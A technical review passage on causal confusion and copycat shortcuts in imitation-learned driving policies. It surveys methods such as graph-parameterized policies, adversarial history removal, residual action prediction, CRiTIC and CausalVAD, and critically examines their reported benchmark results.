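*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two hypothetical networks of identical design, trained on the same drives. One receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both networks fit the recordings well, but only the one without the dashboard drives well on the road. The network that receives the dashboard has learned to brake only when the light is on, and the light stays off until the car brakes.

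In their causal graph, each thing the car observes at a given moment is a node. The observations and action from a moment earlier have arrows to all of these nodes, but only some of the nodes, such as the pedestrian but not the brake light, have an arrow to the driver's current action. The previous moment is therefore a confounder. A pedestrian in the road a tenth of a second ago made the driver brake, which turned on the light. The pedestrian is still there now, so the driver is still braking. The light and the braking therefore go together in the recordings, although the light has no effect on the driver.

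That correlation breaks down when the network drives, because its own actions now determine whether the light is on. Taking over from the expert therefore creates a distribution shift. An intervention would expose the mistake, because the expert would not brake in response if someone switched the light on at random. De Haan and colleagues conclude that a policy must rely only on the true causes of the expert's actions to be as robust as possible to such shifts.

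In principle, a network given the pedestrian's exact position would gain nothing from the light. But it has to learn to find pedestrians among thousands of pixels, while the light is always in the same place and is either on or off. Some causes are also hidden. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the road hazard in this example as a hidden confounder that makes the expert brake and turns on the light. If the cameras can't detect the hazard, the light carries information about it, and even a perfect predictor of the expert's actions would use the light.

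The best driving evidence in the 2019 paper comes from Wang, Devin and colleagues, who trained two identical networks in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Both received overhead images, and one also received the car's past positions.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

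The network with more information predicted the expert's actions more accurately but drove worse. Ordinary overfitting can't explain this, because it would also have worsened the predictions on held-out recordings. The collision counts vary so much that the size of the effect is uncertain, and the comparison doesn't show which part of the history the network misused.

De Haan and colleagues' experiments isolate the cause better, though only in simple control tasks and Atari games. They added the expert's previous action to the policy's input, which in the games meant drawing it as a small number on the screen. For comparison, they trained policies with random noise in place of the previous action in the control tasks, and with no number on the screen in the games. Policies that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those that didn't, or never matched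 them. In Pong, the policies that received it had a lower error on held-out demonstrations but scored fewer points.

### Repeating the last action

Several camera frames give a network much the same information as the brake light, because comparing them shows what the car was just doing. The network infers the expert's previous action and repeats it. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this failure the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*.

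Suppose a driver switches between braking and accelerating once every 10 seconds, and the recording has 10 samples a second. A copycat policy that always repeats the last action is right on 99 of every 100 samples. In an hour of driving, it makes 360 errors in 36,000 samples. A policy that responds to the road but is wrong on 2% of samples makes 720, so it looks twice as bad on the recording. But the copycat is wrong every time the driver changes action. If it starts from a standstill at a red light, it will stay there after the light turns green, because its last action was always to brake.

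Engineers choose the sampling rate, which affects how often this shortcut is right. At one sample a second, repeating the last action would be right only 90% of the time.

Wen and colleagues expect the problem to arise when the expert's actions change slowly and the network can easily recover past actions from its inputs. They looked for it in six simulated robots, including a hopping leg and a walking figure. For each robot, they trained a separate network to predict the next action from the previous nine. In all six cases, the clones' actions were more predictable than the expert's, which means the clones had exaggerated the expert's tendency to keep doing what it was already doing. Some clones of a running robot never started moving.

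Giving the network a single frame removes the shortcut, but a single frame doesn't show how fast the other cars are moving. Chen and colleagues trace the single-frame design back nearly two decades, to a network by LeCun and colleagues that steered an off-road vehicle, and note that some leading systems still use it. If the network also receives the ego vehicle's speed, the shortcut returns, because a speed of zero predicts that a car waiting at a red light will keep braking.

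### One policy for every possible set of inputs

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train policies that rely on different inputs and test which of them works. With *n* input variables, each of which may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, there are 2ⁿ possible graphs. Training a separate network for each would be impractical, so a single network represents them all:

action = f(X ⊙ G, G)

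X is the list of inputs, and G is a list of ones and zeros that marks which inputs the policy may use. ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item, which sets the forbidden inputs to zero. The training procedure picks a new G at random for each example, so the network learns to imitate the expert as well as it can with any subset of the inputs.

The next step is to choose a subset of the inputs. In one version, the algorithm repeatedly picks a subset G, runs the corresponding policy, and records its total reward. A linear regression then weights each input by how much it raised or lowered the reward. The algorithm picks inputs with higher weights more often in later runs and finally keeps the most probable subset.

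Suppose a driving policy has two optional inputs and covers these average distances before making a mistake:

| | Without brake light | With brake light |
|---|---|---|
| Without pedestrian | 2 km | 1 km |
| With pedestrian | 10 km | 3 km |

Including the pedestrian raises the average from 1.5 km to 6.5 km, so it gets a weight of +5. Including the brake light lowers the average from 6 km to 2 km, so it gets a weight of −4. The algorithm keeps the pedestrian and drops the light. With 30 inputs there are over a billion possible graphs, but the regression needs only one weight for each input and a constant. It needs so few because it assumes that the inputs' contributions add up, so it could miss two inputs that help only in combination.

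In the other version, the algorithm runs a mixture of the policies, finds the situations where they disagree most, and asks the expert what to do there. It then favours the inputs used by the policies that agree with the expert's answers.

Nobody has to identify the misleading input for this method, but it needs a reward for each run or an expert to consult. It also needs each input to represent a separate feature of the scene. For the Atari games, a second network compressed each image into 30 or 50 variables. When the researchers mixed the variables together in a simple control task, the results got worse.

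On the two simplest tasks, the method found the correct causes after tens of runs. In Pong and another game, it removed the harm caused by including the previous action in the input. Consulting the expert was ineffective in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues didn't test the method on driving. There, half of the policies it samples at the start would be allowed to use the brake light, and testing them would require letting them drive, which would be reasonable in a simulator but not on a public road.

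### Removing what the past gives away

If engineers suspect that a policy is wrongly relying on the car's past actions, they can try to withhold that information. ChauffeurNet, an early driving network, received its own past motion in only half of its training examples, so it had to use other information in the rest. For cars with laser scanners, Chen and colleagues describe a neater method that uses one camera frame and shifts the past laser scans into a single coordinate system. This removes the car's own movement but preserves that of other cars.

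Wen and colleagues instead train two networks against each other. An encoder turns recent observations into a set of features, from which a decoder predicts the expert's current action. An adversary tries to recover the previous action from the same features. The encoder and decoder learn to minimise

error in predicting the current action − α × (adversary's error in recovering the previous action)

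plus a penalty for passing on more information than necessary. The constant α sets how strongly the encoder tries to defeat the adversary. Because the current and previous actions are usually almost the same, removing everything about the previous action would also remove what the decoder needs. The researchers therefore give the adversary the current action as well. The encoder then gains nothing by hiding what the two actions have in common.

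With this method, the walking robot's average reward rose from 592 to 1,296, and the hopping robot's from 293 to 1,086. For the hopping robot, a version of the method without the information penalty had about ten times the plain clone's error on held-out recordings but earned more than twice its reward. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) calls low error on held-out recordings "necessary but not sufficient" evidence of driving ability. The hopping robot's results suggest that even "necessary" is too strong when comparing policies by their error. *Beyond Planning* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in driving, where a policy cloned from control commands had the lowest offline error of the versions tested but a significantly worse driving score.

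Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their gains with camera images were not significant. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a design for images. One network receives the recent frames and learns to predict the change in the expert's action, aₜ − aₜ₋₁. A second network, the policy, predicts the action itself from only the current frame and the first network's internal features. The policy's errors aren't used to update the first network, so training the policy can't teach the first network to pass on the previous action.

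Repeating the last action amounts to predicting no change, which doesn't require knowing what the last action was. To do better, the first network has to find something in the frames that precedes a change, such as a pedestrian stepping out. In terms of information theory, the aim is to make the features *m* as informative as possible about the current action for someone who already knows the previous one. Chuang and colleagues prove that

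I(m; aₜ | aₜ₋₁) ≥ H(r | aₜ₋₁) − H(r | m)

where r is the change in action, I measures shared information and H measures uncertainty. The data fix the first term on the right, so learning to predict the change reduces the second term and raises the guaranteed minimum. It doesn't guarantee that the features contain nothing about the previous action.

The researchers tested this in CARLA on 25 routes in four kinds of weather. The table gives the average number of successful runs in dense traffic.

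| Method | Training town | New town |
|---|---|---|
| Single frame | 13.1 | 2.0 |
| Several frames | 34.1 | 15.3 |
| Several frames, hiding past ones at random | 35.6 | 11.3 |
| Wen and colleagues' adversary | 31.2 | 8.3 |
| Extra weight on moments when the action changes | 41.9 | 16.3 |
| DAgger | 42.7 | 12.0 |
| Predicting the change in action | 52.0 | 25.7 |

In DAgger, the policy drives, an expert labels the resulting situations with the correct action, and the policy trains again on the enlarged dataset. Here the expert supplied 150,000 labels.

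Past frames helped in this test because Chuang and colleagues withheld the car's speed, so a single frame gave no information about motion. To test more directly for copying, they replaced the past frames with duplicates of the current one, which made a moving car appear to be standing still, and counted how often a policy that had been accelerating stopped accelerating. The ordinary policy with several frames did so in 40.88% of cases and the new one in 16.18%. Some of these responses may have been reasonable, since nothing in the scene seemed to move.

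Another experiment casts doubt on the explanation for why the method works. The first network learned to predict the previous action, the information it was supposed to exclude, instead of the change, and the policy still completed 47 runs. Most of the improvement over 34.1 may therefore come from separating the two networks rather than predicting the change.

Both methods depend on people having identified the previous action as the misleading variable. They don't protect against other misleading variables, such as a roadside sign that happens to be near many of the crossings in the recordings. Chen and colleagues also note that researchers tested such remedies in simplified settings, and that improving the best driving systems this way was still an open problem.

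### Running causal discovery first

Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, apply a causal discovery algorithm before training the part of the policy that controls speed. Their method has four steps:

1. A network compresses an overhead picture of the surrounding vehicles into 128 variables, which it tries to keep independent of one another.
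2. Granger tests check each variable as a possible cause of the ego vehicle's speed.
3. A small network predicts the next speed from the last three values of the variables that pass.
4. A controller accelerates if the predicted speed is above the current one and brakes otherwise, while an existing imitation model chooses the path.

Only two of the 128 variables passed. The researchers changed one variable at a time and reconstructed the picture. One of the two mainly altered the number of cars in front, and the other altered the positions of the cars in front and behind.

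They compared their method with DIM, the imitation model that supplies its paths, on 100 simulated trips in each of two towns. A trip failed if the car hit another car or stood still for at least 15 seconds before running out of time.

| | Failures, training town | Failures, new town |
|---|---|---|
| DIM | 65% | 74% |
| Full method | 20% | 38% |
| Without causal discovery, using all 128 variables | 22% | 42% |
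| Without the effort to keep the variables independent | 81% | 78% |

The full method did far better than DIM, but causal discovery contributed little of the improvement. Leaving it out added two failures per 100 trips in the training town and four in the new one, differences that could easily be due to chance. More of the benefit probably came from the researchers' choice of inputs. The speed predictor receives a picture of the other vehicles but no direct record of the ego vehicle's speed, so it is less able to copy that speed. Causal discovery seemed more useful when the researchers adapted the model to a third town with only 100 samples, where the failure rate was 29% with it and 38% without it.

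The Granger tests identify causes only if no relevant variable is missing, and the researchers left out traffic lights. They argue that including the light would make little difference because there is usually another car in front near a light. But then the light is a hidden common cause of both cars' behavior, and the tests will attribute its influence to the car in front. Nothing would make a policy trained this way stop at a red light when it is first in the queue. The position of the car behind is also a doubtful cause, since that driver is reacting to the ego vehicle's speed.

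### Good scores from the speedometer

The copycat problem affects tests of driving models as well as training. Many researchers evaluate end-to-end models with open-loop tests on nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives. If a car is speeding up by 0.2 metres per second squared, a prediction that it will hold its speed is off by only 0.9 metres after three seconds.

*Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li, Yu and colleagues, who found that removing a model's perception input left its nuScenes scores almost unchanged. The scores depended mostly on the ego vehicle's state, such as its speed. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) reports that, in the same study, a simple network using this state could outperform the most elaborate models. A model can therefore score well on this test without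 learning anything about what makes drivers brake.

Adding a language model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *PixelPilot* (2026) compares three driving models built on language models, giving each either images or the ego vehicle's state. The two earlier models predicted the path much better from the state alone. PixelPilot did better from images, with an average error of 0.71 metres, against 0.90 from the state. This is encouraging, but the result is open-loop.

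*Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) tests whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images, check the speed they are given against the images. When the researchers supplied a false speed for the ego vehicle, the models followed it and did worse than chance at identifying the vehicle's current speed. A person might also trust a speedometer over the view. More worryingly, when the models estimated another vehicle's speed, their answers tracked the ego vehicle's speed more closely than the other vehicle's actual speed. *CausalVAD* (2026) tries to correct for misleading correlations inside an end-to-end network.

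### The same start with a different destination

Zhou and colleagues built a closed-loop test in which continuing as before is often wrong. They took 3,888 scenes from Waymo's public driving data and kept the first second of each. Then they searched the lane map for other destinations the car could have reached by driving straight, turning or changing lanes. Each is as far from the start as the original destination. This produced 9,096 test cases, many of which share a first second but require different driving.

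The researchers tested an imitation planner based on MTR, a leading network for predicting the paths of road users. The Intelligent Driver Model controlled the other cars. The planner reached the destination in 51% of the original scenes but only 21% of the enlarged set. Part of this drop is unrelated to imitation, because the planner follows the path it predicts is most likely, without taking the destination into account. When the researchers instead chose whichever of its six predicted paths ended nearest the destination, it succeeded in 31% of cases. The remaining gap may have arisen because the planner relied too heavily on its first second of motion, or because it had rarely encountered the less common manoeuvres.

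The researchers then added reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from rewards. The policy is rewarded for making progress and reaching the destination, and penalised for coming too close to other vehicles, leaving the road and driving jerkily. The new policy uses the imitation network's internal features, along with the car's position, speed and destination.

| Outcome on the enlarged set | Imitation | Imitation and reinforcement learning |
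|---|---|---|
| Reached destination | 30.8% | 49.6% |
| Collision | 15.6% | 22.3% |
| Left the road | 8.9% | 26.8% |
| Stuck | 44.7% | 1.3% |

Reinforcement learning almost eliminated the stuck cars, but the combined rate of collisions and leaving the road rose from about 25% to 49%. Raising the penalties for both made little difference. Unlike the imitation planner, the new policy also received the destination as an input, so its higher completion rate doesn't show that trial and error corrected the causal relationships the policy had learned. Reinforcement learning without the imitation features reached the destination in only 4% of cases.

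### Whether more data or trial and error helps

More recordings of the same kind don't make a copycat policy less accurate, because repeating the last action is right just as often in ten million hours of driving as in ten. A larger dataset can help a network recognise pedestrians and lights better, which makes it less likely to rely on this shortcut, but it doesn't penalise the shortcut.

*Aero-VPA* (2026), an experiment with drones, suggests that data from a policy's own mistakes don't always remove a shortcut. Such data should be more useful, because they show what the expert would do in situations that the shortcut creates. In the experiment, a cloned policy agreed with the expert's choice of manoeuvre in 98.0% of held-out frames but completed none of its 60 missions. Replacing the previous command with one from another frame changed the policy's output by 0.85 metres per second, while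 replacing the image or the goal in the same way changed it by 0.01. When the researchers withheld the previous command, the policy copied the drone's measured velocity instead. Training with DAgger, which adds the expert's actions for situations the policy reaches, did not remove the shortcut on the expert's frames either.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize reward rather than to imitate human drivers. A policy that brakes only when the brake light is on will crash and lose reward, even if it predicts human driving well. *PerlAD* (2026) describes trial and error as a way to establish causal dependencies, and *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) attributes a similar aim to RAD, an earlier system trained by reinforcement learning in reconstructed scenes.

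*DriveMLP* (2026) tests this more directly by training planners with and without the ego vehicle's state and comparing their closed-loop scores on nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded traffic.

| Planner and training | Without ego state | With ego state |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, cloning | 54.90 | 53.64 |
| Transformer, cloning | 61.25 | 54.76 |
| Simple network, reinforcement learning | 78.79 | 90.38 |

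The same information that lowered the cloned planners' scores raised the other planner's score by more than 11 points. This is good evidence that the ego vehicle's speed is useful and that cloning teaches networks to misuse it. But the other cars in this version of the benchmark replay their recorded movements whatever the planner does, so the result is little evidence of whether the planner has learned how other drivers respond. Reinforcement learning can also pick up false causes. If every simulated pedestrian who steps out does so beside a parked van, a policy that brakes for vans will avoid collisions and may never learn to detect the pedestrian.

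Closed-loop training may also improve one part of driving while a hand-written rule still handles another. *Lao Siji* (2026) further trains openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in scenes reconstructed from recordings. After five rounds of closed-loop training, the system's score was 0.142 higher than after further training on recordings alone, with most of the gain in the first two rounds. The improvement was in lateral control. To avoid the car ahead, the system still relied on the original model's estimate of that car and a hand-written rule for using that estimate. The researchers did not test whether it could learn to brake in closed loop.

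## Networks trained to rely on the right road users

A network that imitates human drivers can brake at the right moment because of the wrong road user. To check for this, a researcher can delete a road user that had no influence on the ego vehicle, then run the network again on the edited recording. If deleting a van parked in a side street changes the predicted path, the network was relying on the van. Several groups have tried to train networks that respond only to the road users that matter. They describe the results as causal, although people supplied much of the causal structure.

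### Deleting road users that didn't matter

The test requires someone to decide which road users mattered. For their *Causal Agents* benchmark, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had people watch 20-second recordings from Waymo's public driving data and mark every car, cyclist and pedestrian that would influence a human driver in any way. Five people labelled each scene, and one vote was enough for a road user to count as causal. The researchers chose this generous rule because deleting a car that mattered would make the test invalid, while keeping an irrelevant one does little harm. Even so, only 13% of the road users in an average scene counted as causal. Most of these had all five votes, but 24% had only one.

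The researchers then deleted all other road users and tested six versions of three prediction networks. Each network proposes six paths for the ego vehicle, and its error is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the six. Deleting these road users changed the error by an average of 25% to 38%, depending on the network.

These percentages count improvements as well as deteriorations, so they don't show how much worse the predictions became. For the network MultiPath++, deletion made the predictions unstable more than it made them worse. The error changed by an average of 0.141 metres in either direction, but the average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, or 5%, because the error fell in 43% of scenes and these decreases offset most of the increases.

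The networks also relied more on a typical causal road user than on a typical non-causal one. Deleting all the causal road users changed the error by an average of 0.145 metres. Deleting all the non-causal ones changed it by nearly as much, 0.131 metres, but there were far more of them. When the researchers deleted equal numbers of each, the change for non-causal road users was only 0.051 metres. Distance may explain some of the difference, since causal road users were 28 metres away on average, compared with 49 metres for road users in general.

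A prediction can also change for reasons other than causal mistakes. Nearly empty scenes may be rare in the training data, and Roelofs and colleagues found signs that networks use parked cars to infer where the road runs. The labels also count only direct causes. In a queue of five cars, labellers were expected to mark only the car directly ahead. If the second car ahead has begun to brake, a good network should predict that the ego vehicle will soon slow down. Deleting that second car should then change the prediction, but the benchmark counts that change as an error.

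Simple changes to training helped somewhat. Training one network on all the data instead of a tenth of it reduced the average change from 37% to 25%. Randomly leaving out stationary road users during training reduced it from 25.1% to 22.3%, without using any labels. In a separate experiment, leaving out road users that people had labelled non-causal reduced it only from 38% to 37%.

Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, tested newer networks and used Shapley values to measure each road user's contribution separately. A road user's Shapley value is the average change in error from adding it to the scene, over every order in which the road users could be added. Suppose the error is 1.0 with no other road users, 0.8 with only A, 1.1 with only B and 0.7 with both. Adding A lowers the error by 0.2 if A comes first and by 0.4 if B is already there, so A's value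 is −0.3. Adding B raises the error by 0.1 if B comes first and lowers it by 0.1 if A is already there, so B's value is zero.

In the network examined most closely, a few road users improved the prediction and many more made it worse. These effects nearly cancelled out, so the network did little better than if it had ignored other traffic. The road users that helped also differed between networks of the same design trained from different random starting points. The causes in a recorded scene don't depend on a network's starting point, so mostly the same road users should help every network that has learned those causes.

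Part of this pattern would appear even if no road user were misleading, because the researchers sorted the road users after comparing the predictions with the outcome. If each had only a small random effect, about half would still seem to help, and keeping only those would improve the score. But the harm was much greater in new scenes than in training scenes, which suggests that the network had overfitted to irrelevant traffic.

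### CRiTIC: a learned graph that limits attention

*Curb Your Attention* (Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues, 2024) presents CRiTIC, a path predictor that estimates a new causal graph for each scene. It first encodes each road user separately, using its recent movement and the surrounding map. For each pair of road users, a causal discovery network then outputs a number between 0 and 1 for the link from one to the other.

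These links control a second network, based on an existing predictor called MTR. MTR is a transformer, a network that updates each road user's features using a sum of the others' features, weighted by numbers called attention weights. CRiTIC multiplies each attention weight by the corresponding link. If a cyclist has an attention weight of 0.4 and a link of 0.1, the cyclist's features get a weight of only 0.04. During training, random noise gets the remaining 0.36, which penalizes the predictor for depending on road users with weak links.

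Nobody gives the discovery network the correct links. It learns them from three sources:

- **Prediction errors.** Weakening the link from a useful road user makes the predicted paths worse.
- **A penalty for too many links.** The researchers choose a small expected share of links, and the penalty grows as the graph departs from it. Without this, the network could simply link everyone.
- **A reconstruction task.** The program hides some road users' features, and a small network has to restore them from the features of the road users linked to them.

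A link therefore means that one road user helps to predict another, given a limit on the number of links. This is Granger's idea of a cause, and it has the weakness described earlier, that a hidden common cause can also produce a link. People chose to connect road users rather than parts of the map, and decided how many links to expect and what to replace an unlinked road user with. The data determined which links are strong in a particular scene.

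Some methods learn less of the graph than this. In *Causal-Inspired Multi-Agent Decision-Making via Graph Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) link two vehicles at a simulated junction whenever they are within 10 metres of each other along one axis and 30 metres along the other. Their network learns which vehicle features to treat as causal, but the graph's links are set by this fixed distance rule and have no direction.

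Ahmadi and colleagues repeated the deletion test with networks trained to predict only the ego vehicle's path:

| Network | Share of links kept | Error in full scene | Error after deletion | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | no limit | 0.339 m | 0.360 m | 21.5% |
| CRiTIC | 20% | 0.362 m | 0.380 m | 16.0% |
| CRiTIC | 4% | 0.389 m | 0.399 m | 9.9% |

With the sparsest graph, CRiTIC's average change was 54% smaller than MTR's. But MTR's predictions were still closer to the recorded path after the deletion than those of either version of CRiTIC were before it. On Waymo's standard test, which also covers other road users' paths, the two were about equally accurate, with errors of 0.603 metres for CRiTIC and 0.605 for MTR.

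A network that ignored all other traffic would show no change. Ahmadi and colleagues make this point and recommend treating the number of links as a trade-off to settle through safety analysis.

They also compared the learned links with the human labels, using a measure on which a perfect match scores 1. Random guessing would score about 0.13, the share of road users labelled causal. CRiTIC scored 0.373, so it found some of the same road users as the labellers but missed or misjudged many. Ranking road users by distance would also beat random guessing, because the causal ones tend to be closer, but the paper doesn't report a score for that ranking.

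Removing the discovery network from CRiTIC raised the average change from 15.4% to 23.6%, so the improvement didn't come from the other alterations to MTR. However, when the researchers opened every link in the trained network, it remained more robust than the other predictors. At least part of the benefit therefore came from training under a restriction. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that training had aligned the predictor's own attention with the graph. Training may also have made the predictor rely less on other road users in general.

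The results in unfamiliar places are also mixed. The researchers trained both networks on some of the locations and driving scenarios in INTERACTION, a dataset recorded at 11 sites around the world, and tested them on others.

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, MTR | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Average error, CRiTIC | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Final-position error, MTR | 0.34 | 1.07 | 0.73 |
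| Final-position error, CRiTIC | 0.51 | 1.07 | 0.56 |

Ahmadi and colleagues report that CRiTIC improves performance across domains by up to 29%. This figure is the reduction in the gap between average error in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Most of the reduction came from CRiTIC doing worse than MTR in familiar conditions. In unfamiliar conditions, its average error was 0.03 lower than MTR's and its final-position error was the same.

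### CausalVAD and the adjustment formula

In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) modified VAD, an end-to-end model that plans a path from camera images. VAD first builds an overhead representation of the scene, then extracts a list of features for each object, map element and moving road user. Tang and colleagues drew a causal graph of these stages by hand and looked for places where the surroundings could act as a confounder. For example, if other cars in the training data brake mostly at junctions, the model may learn to slow down at empty junctions and react too late to a car braking elsewhere.

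The standard correction is the adjustment formula:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z)

For example, X could be whether the car ahead brakes, Y whether the driver slows down, and z each of the possible surroundings, such as a junction or open road. This is the general form of the averaging used in earlier sections for the traffic light and the wet road.

The formula works only if z covers every confounder, and nobody has labelled the relevant surroundings in the camera footage. Tang and colleagues use a substitute, which they build in three steps:

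1. They run a trained VAD over all the training data and collect its features for objects, map elements and moving road users.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts these features into 10, 3 and 6 groups respectively. The centre of each group stands for one kind of surroundings.
3. They train a new network that compares the current features with these centres, estimates the part that the surroundings account for, and subtracts it:

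corrected features = features − gate × estimated contribution of the surroundings

The network learns the gate, a set of numbers that limit how much it subtracts.

The subtraction assumes that a feature is the sum of a causal part and a part due to the surroundings. Even if that is true, CausalVAD only subtracts the contribution of the present surroundings, whereas the formula would replace it with their average contribution. Tang and colleagues describe their method as an approximation to the formula and do not claim that it proves the causal effect can be recovered from the data.

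A more basic problem is that clustering can't distinguish a confounder from a cause. The researchers chose ten object groups because nuScenes has ten object categories, so the groups might simply correspond to cars, buses, pedestrians and so on. The network also has the same training objective as VAD, which is mainly to match the recordings. If the surroundings help the network imitate the driver, training favours keeping the gate nearly closed. The researchers supplied the causal graph, the number of groups and the places where subtraction happens, and the data determined the group centres and the amount subtracted.

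The test results are nevertheless good. On nuScenes, CausalVAD reduced the average error of a small version of VAD from 0.74 to 0.54 metres and its collision rate from 0.44% to 0.11%. These are open-loop results, with the limitations described in the previous section. About three-quarters of the scenes involve driving straight ahead. VAD's error rose from 0.75 metres on straight drives to 1.07 on turns, an increase of 43%, while CausalVAD's rose from 0.55 to 0.69, an increase of 25%. These figures seem inconsistent, since each model's overall error is lower than its error on either kind of drive.

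To test the models' dependence on the ego vehicle's speed, the researchers supplied false values and measured the average error:

| Speed supplied | VAD | CausalVAD |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.74 m | 0.54 m |
| Zero | 6.94 m | 4.80 m |
| Half the true speed | 3.80 m | 2.84 m |
| 1.5 times the true speed | 4.08 m | 3.26 m |
| 100 metres per second | 18.31 m | 6.01 m |

CausalVAD was more accurate in every row, but it still relied heavily on speed. Both models' errors grew about ninefold when the supplied speed was zero and about fivefold when it was half the true speed. CausalVAD's error grew proportionally much less than the baseline's only when the supplied speed was an unrealistic 100 metres per second. Tang and colleagues write that their baseline has no ego-status inputs, so it is unclear where the false speed entered the network.

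The researchers then ran both models, trained only on nuScenes, in two simulators. In NAVSIM, where other traffic doesn't react to the ego vehicle, the score rose from 80.5 with VAD to 87.2 with CausalVAD. The improvement carried over to Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulator, where the success rate rose from a very low 14% to 19%. With the speed set to zero, the success rate fell to 2% for VAD and 5% for CausalVAD.

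None of these tests shows that removing confounding caused the improvement. CausalVAD has 4.7 million more parameters than the baseline and extra layers that filter its features. Tang and colleagues argue that dropout, which hides features at random during training, would discard useful as well as misleading information, but they give no results for a model trained with it. The average error rose only from 0.54 metres to 0.58 with half as many groups, and to 0.56 with roughly twice as many. Replacing the group centres with random ones would be a more informative test. If the error stayed near 0.54, the extra layers would explain the gain better than the correction for confounding.

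### CausalDrive: intention and style

*CausalDrive* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates a driver's path into intention, which is where the car should go, and style, which is how the driver gets there in traffic, for instance by following, yielding or overtaking. A car that drifts left may be preparing to turn, or it may be overtaking while heading straight on, and the recorded path alone doesn't show which.

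A set of rules constructs the intended path. The program finds the lane that best matches the car's position and direction, then follows connected lanes that fit the navigation command. It sets the speed according to the car's current speed, speed limits, traffic rules and bends. It doesn't use the recorded path or any information about other road users. One network learns to reproduce these constructed paths, and a second learns the difference between them and what the expert did:

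final path = intended path + style adjustment

The second network proposes several adjustments, and a third ranks the resulting paths using scores learned from a simulator.

Wei and colleagues interpret the intended path as roughly what the car would do, starting from its current position and speed, if the surrounding road users were removed. They assume the split between intention and style, calling it a "causal modeling assumption", and learn from the data only how experts deviate from the constructed path.

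Those deviations can have causes other than traffic. If the rules set a speed of 15 metres per second and a driver does 13 on an empty road because of rain, the driver is 8 metres behind the intended path after four seconds. CausalDrive counts all 8 metres as style. Other cars can also affect the supposedly traffic-free intention. A car stopped behind a queue has a current speed of zero, so its intended path starts from a standstill, even though it would already have been moving without the queue.

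On NAVSIM, CausalDrive scored 91.2, compared with 88.1 for DiffusionDrive, the model it builds on. With only the intended path, it scored 78.7, mainly because the car came too close to others. Adding the style adjustment raised the score to 89.9. The ranking network, which is unrelated to the causal split, added the remaining 1.3 points, more than a third of the gain over DiffusionDrive. DiffusionDriveV2, which uses reinforcement learning and has no such split, also scored 91.2.

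ResAD, another planner in the comparison, also predicts differences from a reference path, but its reference is the path the car would follow by inertia. It scored 88.8, 1.1 points below the version of CausalDrive without the ranking network. The two planners differ in other ways, but the small gap suggests that the traffic-free path adds only a little more than a simpler reference does.

The split may be more useful in difficult scenes and with limited data. In a newer version of the benchmark, CausalDrive led DiffusionDriveV2 by 2.0 points overall and by 9.9 in scenes where the expert departed furthest from the intended path, although CausalDrive's own rules selected those scenes. It also did better than both DiffusionDrive models when all three trained on the same random subsets of the data. Its lead over DiffusionDriveV2 narrowed as the subsets grew, as expected if the rules supply knowledge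 that DiffusionDriveV2 has to learn from recordings.

### What a matched non-causal network would show

A network can become more robust without learning a better causal graph. Suppose a network predicts how hard the ego vehicle will brake by adding 0.8 if the car ahead is braking and 0.2 if a van is parked nearby. Halving both numbers halves the effect of deleting the van, so the network looks more robust, but it also predicts too little braking when the car ahead brakes. A network that had learned the right cause would lower only the 0.2.

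Researchers must also delete influential road users and check that the prediction changes to detect the difference. Roelofs and colleagues did this, but Ahmadi and colleagues report deleting only non-causal road users when testing CRiTIC. This check can show whether the network responds, but not whether its response is correct, because the recorded path is no longer the correct prediction once an influential car is gone.

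Some methods are also trained for the stability that is later taken as evidence in their favour. CaDeT, a path predictor from 2024, separates features it treats as causal from those it treats as spurious. According to Jost and colleagues, training replaces the spurious features with substitutes and teaches the network to keep its prediction the same. CaDeT's stability under similar changes therefore can't confirm that it separated the features correctly.

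A fairer comparison for CRiTIC would use the same predictor, training data, noise and number of links, but link each road user to its nearest neighbours instead of the ones the discovery network chooses. If this version were as robust as CRiTIC, the benefit would come from limiting information about other traffic. If CRiTIC did better, its choice of road users would matter, although those road users could still be good predictors without being causes.

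The bottleneck that Jost and colleagues add to existing predictors comes close to this comparison. It compresses the features of surrounding road users by minimising

−I(Y; T | X) + β × I(N; T | X)

where Y is the future path of the road user in question, X its own past movement, N the information about its neighbours, and T the compressed version of N. I measures shared information. The first term rewards T for helping to predict the path, and the second penalises it for carrying more information about the neighbours than necessary. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. The method has no causal graph and needs no labels, yet Jost and colleagues report that it made several predictors more robust and often more accurate. Limiting information can therefore produce at least some of the benefit that other researchers attribute to causal structure.

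Testing the graph itself requires different evidence. Researchers could train CRiTIC several times from different random starting points and check whether it links the same road users in the same scenes. They could also run it in a simulator with known rules for how cars react, force one car to brake, and check whether the cars that respond are the ones the graph links to the braking car.

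## Human-labelled causes in driving models that reason in language

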